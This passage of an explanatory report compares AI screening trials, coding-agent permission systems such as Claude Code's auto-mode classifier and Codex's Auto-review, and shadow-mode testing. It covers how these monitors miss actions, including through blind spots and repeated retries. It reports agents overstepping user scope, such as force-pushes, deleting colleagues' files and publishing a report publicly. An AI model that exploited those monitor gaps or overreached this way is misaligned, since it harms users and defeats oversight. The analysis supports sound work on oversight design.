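The MASAI scores suggest that radiologists could save a lot of work by not reading low-scoring scans. In the first analysis, about three-quarters of the scans in the AI group had scores of 1 to 7, and radiologists found only six cancers among them. If nobody had read these scans, screening would have missed those six. The programme would also have needed another way to deal with symptoms. Radiologists recalled 440 women with scores of 1 to 9, 114 of them because they had reported symptoms such as a lump.

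Eisemann and colleagues simulated screening in which radiologists did not read any scan the AI had tagged as normal. This cut readings by 56.7% and recalls by 15% compared with the control group, while cancer detection was still 16.7% higher. The simulation assumed that radiologists would read the remaining scans as before. In practice, cancer would be about twice as common in the scans they read, which might make them more alert or more inclined to recall healthy women.

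A Spanish trial tested the idea on new patients. Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026) enrolled 31,301 women between March 2022 and January 2024 and applied two reading strategies to each woman's scans. One was standard double reading. In the other, the software classed low-risk scans as normal without a reading, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the radiologists read about a third of the scans under the AI strategy.

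The AI strategy reduced workload by 63.6% and increased detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, according to the abstract on cancer.fr (2026). Recalls rose by 14.8%, too much to meet the trial's standard for non-inferiority. The additional recalls must have come from the scans that radiologists read with AI support, because the software classed the unread scans as normal. A programme might therefore be able to reduce recalls and keep most of the workload reduction by changing how it presents the AI's findings to radiologists.

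Standard double reading continued alongside the AI strategy, so no woman in the trial depended on the software alone. This made the trial safer and gave radiologists a chance to find cancers in scans that the software had cleared. The trial therefore does not establish how well the software would perform over several years without that check.

The UK is testing a more cautious change. Yesil (2026), in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*, describes a trial with 700,000 women at 30 sites in which software replaces the second reader, so a radiologist still reads each scan. In *Real potential but not a quick fix*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the start of recruitment for the trial, called EDITH, but warns that it will not remove the immediate need for more radiologists.

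## Coding agents and the approval of individual actions

A coding agent, which writes and runs software for its user, may take hundreds of actions to finish a single task, whereas a screening programme makes one main decision about each scan. The agent reads and edits files, installs packages and runs shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). Most of these actions are harmless, but a few could delete a company's data. At first, developers had the user approve almost every action. They have since handed much of that work to a second AI model, partly because users were approving nearly everything.

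### Six permission modes

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has six permission modes that determine what it may do without asking. The table is based on Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

| Mode | What runs without a prompt | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files | Sensitive work |
| Accept edits | Also file edits and common file commands, such as moving and copying | Code the user is reviewing anyway |
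| Plan | Reading and exploring, with no edits until the user approves a plan | Studying a project before changing it |
| Auto | Everything, subject to background safety checks | Long tasks |
| Don't ask | Only actions the user approved in advance | Automated scripts |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything, without checks | Isolated machines |

In manual mode, the user gives prior approval. Bypass mode allows monitoring at best, since a user can interrupt only while watching. In auto mode, a separate model, the classifier, reviews risky actions before they run. This moves the user from the role Feng and colleagues call "approver" towards the one they call "observer".

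Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview in March 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that with an approval prompt for every command, nobody could start a large task and walk away. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, interactive sessions now start in auto mode on nearly all plans, although organisations using the settings for American health-privacy law still start in manual mode.

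Users can add rules to always allow, always ask about or always refuse particular commands. Claude Code also treats a few drastic commands differently, such as deleting the user's home directory. In auto mode, the terminal prompts the user to approve such a deletion and refuses it if nobody answers within two minutes, much as IMDA recommends when supervisors are absent.

### What the classifier reviews

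Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* sorts actions into three tiers:

1. **Allowed tools.** Tools that cannot change anything, such as file search, run at once, and so do commands the user has approved in advance. Auto mode suspends very broad approvals, because a rule that allows every Python program would let the agent do almost anything without review.
2. **Edits inside the project.** The agent may change files in the project folder, since the user can inspect and undo the edits with version control, software that keeps a history of the code.
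3. **Everything else.** Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the classifier.

The current version also sends some edits inside the project to the classifier, including changes to Claude Code's own settings.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the same model processes the same input again, reasoning step by step, and its second answer is final. Most actions pass the first stage and skip the second, which saves computing time.

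The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue for a bad command. It doesn't receive the results of earlier actions either. When Anthropic included both, the classifier did worse on a test set of overreaching actions. But if the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that ID in a list or made it up.

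In March, the default list had more than twenty kinds of blocked action, in four groups:

- **Destroying or leaking data**, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk or sending internal files outside the company.
- **Weakening security**, such as switching off logs or changing the agent's own permissions.
- **Trusting unknown things**, such as running code from an outside source or searching for passwords that might work.
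- **Bypassing review or affecting other people**, such as releasing software to customers or changing a colleague's jobs.

Many of these actions are allowed if the user asked for them. In its configuration guide, Anthropic distinguishes a general request from specific consent. "Clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a project's code, but "force-push this branch" does. Some blocks apply whatever the user requests.

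Anthropic has loosened at least one default since March. The original list blocked pushing code directly to a project's main branch, which can skip review by colleagues. Claude Code now allows this by default, though it still checks what the push contains.

### The March tests and a base-rate example

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 invented attempts to send data outside the company.

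| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Invented data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 20 are dangerous. The full classifier blocks 0.4% of the 9,980 harmless ones, or about 40. It misses 17% of the dangerous ones, so three or four get through. About 40 of the 57 or so actions it blocks are therefore harmless. Most blocks are false alarms, even though the classifier blocks only one harmless action in 250.

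With the first stage alone, only one or two dangerous actions would get through, but the classifier would block about 850 harmless ones. Adding the second stage avoids roughly 810 of these needless blocks but misses two more dangerous actions. By the same comparison as in breast screening, this is worthwhile if a miss does less than about 390 times as much harm as a needless block. A needless block usually means one retry, and deleting a customer database could do far more harm than 390 retries. But if the agent stopped 850 times, many users would switch to bypass mode, where nothing catches the 18 or 19 dangerous actions that the first stage would have blocked.

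The 17% figure represents about nine of 52 actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The set also lacks overreach that nobody noticed, because Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no version that was better overall.

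### Repeated refusals

After a refusal, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer way to continue. If the classifier refuses three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code pauses auto mode and goes back to asking the user. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, false alarms alone would reach the limit of twenty only after about 5,000 actions.

The limit matters because each new attempt is another chance for the classifier to make a mistake. If it misses a dangerous action with probability $m$, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts gets through is

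$$1-(1-m)^k.$$

With $m$ at 17%, the chance that at least one attempt gets past the classifier is 43% for three attempts and 98% for twenty. Real attempts are not independent, since a classifier that refuses a command once will often refuse a similar one. An agent that keeps trying after a refusal is still more dangerous than one that stops.

In the March design, reaching either limit ended the process if no user was present. The current version refuses the action and lets the agent keep working. This prevents a few false alarms from ending an overnight job, but it also means that reaching a limit no longer stops the agent when nobody is there to take over.

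### Limits the user never stated

The classifier did much worse in an independent test. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. For each task, they had a list of the items the agent was allowed to change. They recorded what the agents tried to do and what each product's automatic checker decided.

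| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

The checkers lacked information they needed. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of ticket numbers. Some of those files belonged to a colleague, but nothing in the request excluded them. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions across the three products, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

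Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating the limits, such as whose files the agent could delete, and resubmitted the same actions. Claude Code's checker now approved 8% of the out-of-scope actions, Codex's 20–26% and Qwen Code's 20%. All three blocked only 2–3% of the authorised ones. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, they attempted no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

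A stronger checker model did not reliably help. Replacing Claude Code's checker with a stronger model cut misses from 10 to 1 of 24 actions, but only because the new model declined to answer at the second stage and Claude Code blocks an action when the checker gives no answer. Decisions also varied between runs, with Claude Code's usual checker missing 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions on three occasions.

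These tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so the rates don't apply to ordinary programming. But the difference between blocking 0.4% and 37% of harmless actions shows how much a checker's error rate depends on the work. A user can also address the main cause by writing one sentence about whose files the agent may touch, which takes less effort than approving a hundred commands.

Stating the limits doesn't help if a command's text doesn't show what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears out old build files and rebuilds a program. It deletes only temporary files in one project but deletes the source code in another, because the projects' build instructions differ. A person or classifier that reads only the command can't tell which it will delete.

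Caper, a system built by Wu and colleagues, first runs each command in a copy of the working environment, without network access. A model then compares the observed effects with the user's request, and the system either keeps the result or restores the earlier state. When a tool hid harmful behavior, 7.8% of tasks ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 35.3% under the six existing systems tested. Caper blocked only 1% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. The researchers' version of Claude Code's auto mode used another company's model as its classifier, so the comparison doesn't measure Anthropic's product. Caper can't undo anything that leaves the computer, so an email or a payment would still need approval in advance.

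### Planted commands and habitual clicking

Users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts in Anthropic's March figures and 97% in its August figures. Such a high rate can be consistent with careful review. If 20 actions in 10,000 are dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of them. Checking whether users catch planted errors is a better test of their attention.

Anthropic tried this with 1,053 paid professional testers, whom it hired through a research company. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment, knowing that someone was evaluating them but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did nothing harmful. The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%, and auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 cases, or 89%. The published counts give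 this breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If these testers had checked everything auto mode allowed, they would have caught six more commands and raised the total from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is consistent with approval fatigue, though the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been faster and less careful from the start. Even the early rate is low, so fatigue within a session explains only a small part of the failures to refuse.

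There are good reasons not to apply the 13.6% to all human review. Anthropic commissioned the study and sells the product that did better. The testers had no stake in the code, and a developer whose own database is at risk might read more carefully. The study also compared the product with people clicking through a long series of routine prompts, which is a different job from reviewing one unusual request a day that comes with an explanation.

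The 89% may also overstate how well auto mode works in real use. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, while Anthropic's March misses and those in Yang and colleagues' test mostly depended on what the user had authorised. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the same sessions, which matters because a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The study is strong evidence that routine prompts protect users poorly, but weaker evidence about how much harm auto mode prevents.

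### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how clearly the user had requested the action. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Serious harm was defined as harm at least as bad as deleting rows from a database that customers depend on.

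These are percentages of flagged sessions, so they depend on how often the safety system flags each mode. If the system flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 auto mode sessions, the rates would correspond to 63 harmful manual sessions and 72 harmful auto mode sessions, which would reverse the ranking.

Users also chose their own mode. If they kept manual approval for their riskiest work, manual sessions would contain more serious accidents even if the approval prompts helped. Some of Anthropic's customers do this. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each command himself when he works on live infrastructure.

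Auto mode refused at least one action in about 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, false alarms alone would produce the same figure if each session had 26 harmless actions. Gusto would need to check a sample of the refusals to find out how many prevented harm.

### What should still go to a person

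The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past it. He is more concerned about deliberate attacks on agents, and wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's good results against such attacks. He would rather give agents no access to data or tools that could cause harm.

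Anthropic recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers rely on. Although people in the study caught one dangerous command in seven, this advice makes sense if the person reviews only those changes and has time to understand them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also distinguished between having a reviewer and having enough time for a review.

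*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a safeguard that sends a person five actions to approve with one that sends hundreds. Because of approval fatigue, the second has "more oversight and the worse outcome".

Claude Code's "ask" rules allow the first arrangement. A team can leave auto mode on and require a person to approve every push of code or every message to someone else. The platform engineering manager at Garner Health, another customer in Vorwerck's article, doesn't let auto mode approve Slack messages or emails. Ask rules match the text of a command, so a push written in a different form may not trigger them. Instructions in the conversation are even less reliable. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier will enforce it, but the instruction can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation. A rule that refuses the command outright doesn't have this problem.

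Anthropic's experience gives some support to Willison's preference for limiting access. *How we contain Claude across products* reports that a sandbox, which restricts the files and network addresses a program can reach, cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. The agent could work freely inside the sandbox because its mistakes could not spread far. A sandbox also doesn't depend on the user's expertise. Programmers can usually read a shell command, but many office workers can't, so Anthropic uses a more isolated environment for Cowork, its agent for office work. However, useful work often requires access to the network or other systems, and someone has to configure each exception.

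### Approving the plan

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions. In plan mode, the agent studies the project and proposes what it will do. The user can edit the plan, send it back, or approve it. Users who approve a plan also choose whether to approve later edits one by one or let auto mode handle them.

The higher rejection rate suggests that users read plans and have opinions about them. It doesn't mean that they catch more danger in plans. Many probably reject a plan because they want a different feature or a simpler design, and Anthropic didn't plant dangerous steps in plans as it did in prompts.

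Users can judge a plan more easily than a raw command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that plans and side-by-side views of file changes give the user the most information, while the most common type of prompt shows a single-line raw command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them, including 80 in which the user had turned on automatic approval and 31 in which the prompt was uninformative. One such prompt asked permission to run a setup script without showing its contents.

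Suppose a task takes 200 commands. If a user spends three seconds on each one, approving them all takes ten minutes. If she instead spends five minutes on the plan and then relies on auto mode, she uses half the time and is more likely to notice that the plan includes deleting files but doesn't specify whose. If she then states whose files the agent may delete, Yang and colleagues' results suggest that both the agent and the classifier will respect that limit much more often.

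Approving a plan can't fully replace checking actions. The agent writes the plan before anything has gone wrong, and a dangerous command may be its response to an unexpected error. In one of Anthropic's internal incidents, an upload to a company drive failed and the agent tried to publish the report on a public website instead, but auto mode blocked the attempt. A plan that listed only the upload would have looked fine.

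### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, begins with a sandbox and reviews only the actions that need to leave it or otherwise require approval. In its default mode, a person approves those actions. With Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, a second agent approves or refuses them. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from internal use:

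| Stage | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewing agent | 720 |
| Approved | 713 |
| Refused, and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Refused, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times, while auto-review did so three times. The user never sees the 713 actions that auto-review approved, so its safety depends on how many of those were harmful.

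In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer refused 90.3% of invented overreaching actions. That rate isn't directly comparable with the 83% that Claude Code's classifier caught in March, because Anthropic used real cases. OpenAI also reports that the reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of actions that users had approved. This is a good measure of convenience but a poor measure of safety, since a reviewer that copied users' careless approvals would also score well.

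The two products differ in several other ways, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review* and Anthropic's documentation:

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that skip review | Reading, most edits in the project, and commands that match an allow rule | Anything the sandbox and existing rules permit |
| What the reviewer receives | The user's messages and the agent's actions | Also the agent's visible messages and the results of its actions |
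| Limit on refusals | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews in one turn |
| What happens at the limit | The user approves actions again, if present | Codex stops the current turn |

In Yang and colleagues' test, giving checkers the results of earlier actions reduced misses only when requests stated the limits. In those cases, the average miss rate fell from 9% to 2% because the checkers could match the files to the rules.

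A user who disagrees with a refusal by Auto-review can approve that exact action for one retry. Auto-review still checks the retry and can refuse it again if the organisation's policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

Trębacz and colleagues separate the reviewer from the working agent because an agent trained to finish a task may treat oversight as an obstacle. That is also a reason not to let the agent control its own monitoring. They warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security. It never examines what the agent does inside the sandbox, where the agent could still ruin a day's work on the project.

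### From approving to interrupting

Before auto mode existed, many users had already stopped approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Among those with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from the user's message until the agent stops.)

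Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving actions in advance to actively monitoring them. That is plausible, but part of the increase may occur because users who have turned off approval prompts can no longer object there and have to interrupt instead. Many interruptions also have little to do with safety. The most common reason, accounting for 32%, was to supply technical context or a correction, and another 17% occurred because the agent was slow or doing too much. Anthropic also did not measure whether users interrupted before harmful actions took effect.

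The agent can also stop by itself. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic found that on complex tasks the agent stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. By contrast, *SWE-chat* (2026), which analysed conversations from real users, found that users interrupted more often (3.5–5.2% of turns) than Claude Code asked for clarification (3.0–3.2%). Users also objected to or corrected the agent's work after about 46% of their requests, so they were checking the results even when they let it run.

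However, people who check an agent's code thoroughly may not be equally careful with its requests for permission. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that researchers have studied code review and permission prompts separately, so it is unclear whether care with one extends to the other. A developer could find every bug in the finished program without learning that the agent had copied a password into a log while writing it.

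Auto mode weakens both of these safeguards. It encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, and it makes longer unattended runs practical. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the driverless-vehicle company Nuro, told Vorwerck that he usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when needed. One agent he started at 10 p.m. worked until 5 a.m. and left three proposed code changes for him to review. He could reject those changes in the morning, but overnight only the classifier and Nuro's own restrictions could have stopped a harmful command.

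## Shadow mode in hospitals and software workflows

Shadow mode is fairly simple for a model that only outputs a score, but harder for an agent that changes things. In medicine it has several names besides "silent trial", including "silent evaluation" and "shadow trial" (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025).

### How a shadow run works

In shadow mode, the organisation copies each live input to the new system, stores the output and hides it from the people who make the decision. *Continuous deployment*, a checklist from Amazon Web Services, describes the usual arrangement for software. Both the old and new models receive the traffic, but users get only the old model's responses. Staff compare the two models' outputs and then manually put the new model into production.

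At the refund desk, the new system would receive each claim at the same time as the clerk and record "refund" or "refuse", along with the time and its version number. The clerk would decide without seeing the system's answer. The system has to record its answer then because, if the shop ran it on the same claims a month later, the order history might already show that the clerk had paid, and the system could copy his decision. The shop also has to disconnect the system from the payment service, or some customers will get two refunds.

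Later, someone compares the stored answers with what happened or with what people decided. Outcomes are the better measure where they exist. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month silent run at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, in which a model predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions. Clinicians could not see the predictions, and each child's discharge date later showed how accurate they were. A shop has no similar record of which refused customers were honest, so it has to compare the system's answers with its clerks' decisions.

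A shadow system can process every case because nobody acts on its answers. The shop's system would process 30,000 claims in three months, while a 1% canary release would take 25 years to process as many. However, a claim counts as evidence only if someone can establish the right answer.

### A kidney model that failed on live images

An early silent trial at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children shows how badly a model can fail when it first runs on live data. The model used ultrasound images to estimate whether infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor urine drainage, had an obstruction that would need surgery. Some cases clear up without treatment and others need surgery, so doctors repeat the scans for years and sometimes add painful tests.

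*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) reports that between August and December 2020, doctors treated patients as usual while a separate research team ran the model on images from the same visits. The table gives results for the version of the model that used only images. AUROC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen obstructed kidney above a randomly chosen unobstructed one, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin.

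| Test | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old images set aside for testing | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial, 523 kidneys | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| The same kidneys, with images re-saved as JPEGs | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Second silent trial, 711 kidneys, retrained model | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

In the first silent trial, the model classified every kidney as obstructed. The researchers suspected the cause was a change in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data (35 weeks on average, compared with 61) and more often had the obstruction on the right side. But giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51.

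The main cause was the file format. The training images were JPEGs, while the live images were PNGs, and saving the live images as JPEGs restored most of the lost performance. The original test couldn't have revealed this because its images came from the same archive as the training images. Kwong and colleagues then retrained the model on both sets of data and ran a second silent trial with new scans.

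The model was still less useful than its final AUROC suggests. At the chosen threshold, it would have flagged nearly half of the kidneys that did not need surgery, up from 31% in the original test. The researchers had chosen a threshold that favoured sensitivity because they considered a missed obstruction especially harmful.

### Whether later systems do better

Such drops are common, though the evidence is thin. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), a review of research up to February 2026, found only 18 studies of clinical AI after development that met its criteria. Good results on old data often did not persist in new settings. Exceptions included a blood-culture model that stayed stable while researchers monitored it in real time and withheld its output from clinicians.

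El Arab and colleagues also discuss a 2026 review of silent trials by Tikhomirov and colleagues. The review found wide variation in terminology and reporting, and no formal guidance on how to run a silent trial. A supplier's statement that its product passed one therefore means little without details of the trial.

*An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent trial of an agent system built on a language model. The system searched doctors' and nurses' notes for six side effects of cancer immunotherapy, such as inflammation of the lungs or heart, and graded the severity of each. From May to July 2025, it ran silently each morning on new notes at a Boston health system, 884 in total.

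The researchers scored the system with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a system misses events or reports ones that didn't occur. On old notes, the system had scored 0.92 for detecting current events. In the silent run, it scored 0.72 across the presence, cause and certainty of current events, and 0.79 for past events. Its severity grades matched the human reviewer's in 62% of notes. Gallifant and colleagues attribute the decline to newer note templates and a wider range of patients and writing styles. Unlike the Toronto team, they did not find one fault that explained most of the decline.

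### GitHub's four steps for agents

GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code, lets teams use AI agents for routine jobs such as analysing bug reports. GitHub (2026) opened this service, Agentic Workflows, as a public preview in June. GitHub's *Safe Rollout* recommends giving an agent more authority in four steps:

1. **Report only.** The agent reports its findings and changes nothing.
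2. **Previewed writes.** The agent does its full analysis, and the service displays the changes it would have made.
3. **Shadow evaluation.** The agent makes real changes to a disposable copy.
4. **Direct writes.** The agent changes the live project.

GitHub's terms are slightly confusing here, because its previewed writes are closer to ordinary shadow mode than its "shadow evaluation" is.

Suppose an agent reads new bug reports and closes duplicates. A preview would show the project's maintainers that the agent plans to close report 512 as a duplicate of report 498, along with the comment it would post, so they could judge whether that was sensible. But if two users report the same bug a second apart and each report starts its own run of the agent, each run might close the report that started the other, leaving neither open. The maintainers could approve both previews without noticing the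 problem, whereas a test on a copy of the project would expose it. GitHub recommends shadow evaluation for such timing problems, and for checking permissions and changes that span several projects.

A classifier doesn't need a preview or a copy of the project, because its output can simply be hidden. The kidney model produced a probability, which the hospital could hide without affecting anything else. An agent's output is often a change, and its next step may depend on that change. For example, an agent that opens a bug report and then links to it from another page needs the new report's number. A preview doesn't create the report, so the agent has nothing to link to. On a copy, the agent can complete both steps without touching the live project.

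Previews are possible because the agent doesn't have permission to write to the project. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* explains that the agent submits a structured request, which a separate program with limited permissions carries out. In preview mode, the service displays the request without carrying it out. According to GitHub's *Staged Mode*, a team can also preview one kind of change while allowing others. For example, the service might post the agent's comments but only display its proposed code changes.

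GitHub suggests running the agent on a real event, reading the preview, adjusting the instructions and repeating until the output looks right. This is a good way to improve an agent, but it measures performance poorly because the team has fitted the instructions to the cases it is checking. The team should then freeze the instructions and test them on new cases. Maintainers should also make their own decisions on some of those cases before opening the preview, to limit automation bias.

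When teams compare an agent's predictions with later corrections, GitHub advises recording who or what made each correction. If another automated program reopens a bug report, that is weak evidence that the agent was wrong to close it.

Other companies also separate read access from write access. The paper *AURA* (2026) describes agents that diagnose faults in recommendation software. The agents can read production data but can edit code only in a sandboxed copy, and a named person is responsible for every change that goes live.

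### What hidden outputs cannot show

A silent trial can measure a system's accuracy and how often it would raise an alert, but it can't show how people will respond. Gallifant and colleagues tested this separately with 17 research staff, who each reviewed notes with and without the system's suggestions. The suggestions cut the median time per note from 428 seconds to 242. The share of notes in which every current severity grade was correct rose from 19.4% to 25.9%.

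Agreement between reviewers rose much more, from 0.22–0.51 to 0.82–0.85 on Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as Cohen's kappa. Much of this probably came from reviewers following the same suggestions. Gallifant and colleagues warn that reviewers may also have followed wrong ones, and they couldn't separate the two effects in their experiment. The silent run would not have shown any of this.

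Shadow mode also can't show what effect acting on a model's predictions would have, because nobody acts on them. The University Hospital of Zurich built a model to predict which patients would miss MRI appointments. McMahon, Kluckert and colleagues (2026) report in *From prediction to practice* that the model's AUROC was 0.61 in a 13-month silent test on 5,882 appointments, slightly below the 0.65 on old data. The hospital then randomly assigned high-risk patients to a reminder call or no call. In the call group, 21.9% missed their appointment, compared with 22.0% in the no-call group.

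The silent test had shown that the model could predict absences somewhat better than chance, but it could not show whether a phone call would prevent them. Patients who answered the phone missed fewer appointments than those who didn't (18.4% compared with 26.7%), but people who answer calls from a hospital may be more likely to turn up anyway. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* recommends a randomised comparison, where feasible, once a model's output leads to action.

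For agents, the problem can begin within a single case. Suppose the refund system would have asked a customer for another photograph, but the clerk paid at once. The customer never sends the photograph, so nobody learns what the system would have decided next. *AI as an intervention* discusses off-policy evaluation, which uses past decisions to estimate the results of a different way of deciding. This method works only if people sometimes took the action being evaluated. If clerks never ask for another photograph, their records can't show how customers respond.

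Shadow mode has one advantage over live use when a model is judged by outcomes. El Arab and colleagues describe research on what happens after a hospital starts acting on a model's warnings. If doctors prevent the predicted harm, the warning looks like a false alarm, and a successful model appears to be getting worse. In shadow mode, the model's predictions can't change the outcomes in this way.

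The human benchmark may be wrong. The kidney model's predictions were scored against whether surgeons had operated. Kwong and colleagues acknowledge that this decision can depend on a family's preferences and a surgeon's judgement. A model that correctly identified an unnecessary operation would have been marked wrong.

### Judging 40 disagreements in 1,000 cases

Suppose the refund system processes 1,000 claims in shadow mode and gives the same answer as the clerks on 960. Its developer might report that it is 96% accurate, but this assumes that the clerks are always right. The figure also doesn't show whether the system wrongly paid claims or wrongly refused them. If the clerks refused 40 claims, a system that paid every claim would agree with them 96% of the time. Guidance on diagnostic tests from the FDA, the American medical regulator, discourages using overall agreement alone for this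 reason.

To find out which answers were right on the other 40 claims, the shop needs a reviewer who neither decided them nor built the system. She sees the customer's message, photographs and order history, but not the clerk's or the system's answer, and makes her own decision. Suppose she agrees with the system on 25 claims and with the clerks on 15.

The result could easily change if she knew who had given each answer. A manager who favored her clerks in ten close cases would turn a 25–15 result for the system into a 25–15 result for the clerks. A developer might favor the system just as much. So the shop should collect every ruling before anyone matches the answers to their sources. Once people know which side is losing, they have a reason to argue over individual claims or change the standard.

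The reviewer should also receive some claims on which the system and clerks agreed, because both may have been wrong. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999) recommended checking at least some agreed cases when researchers compare a new medical test with an imperfect old one. The FDA knows of no valid way to estimate a test's accuracy by resolving disagreements alone. If the shop mixes 100 randomly chosen agreed claims with the 40 disputed ones, the reviewer won't know which are which. If she finds that 5 of the 100 were wrong, the shop can estimate that about 48 of all 960 agreed claims were wrong.

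| | Claims | System wrong | Clerks wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreed | 40 | 15 | 25 |
| Agreed (estimate) | 960 | 48 | 48 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **63** | **73** |

The system's estimated error rate is 6.3%. The disagreements suggested a rate of 4%, and the rate would be 1.5% if every agreed answer were right. The estimate is rough because 5 mistakes in a sample of 100 are compatible with a total error rate of about 3% to 12%. A larger sample of agreed claims would narrow this range.

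The system made ten fewer mistakes than the clerks. Any wrong answers they agreed on count equally against both, so they don't affect this difference. But the difference is weak evidence that the system is better. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 25–15 would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

Shared mistakes are especially likely if the system learned from the clerks' past decisions. For example, if clerks have always accepted a certain kind of edited photograph, the system will probably accept it too. The shop should also count claims that the system marked "unsure". The FDA warns that discarding unclear results is likely to bias the estimate.

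### The gate out of shadow mode

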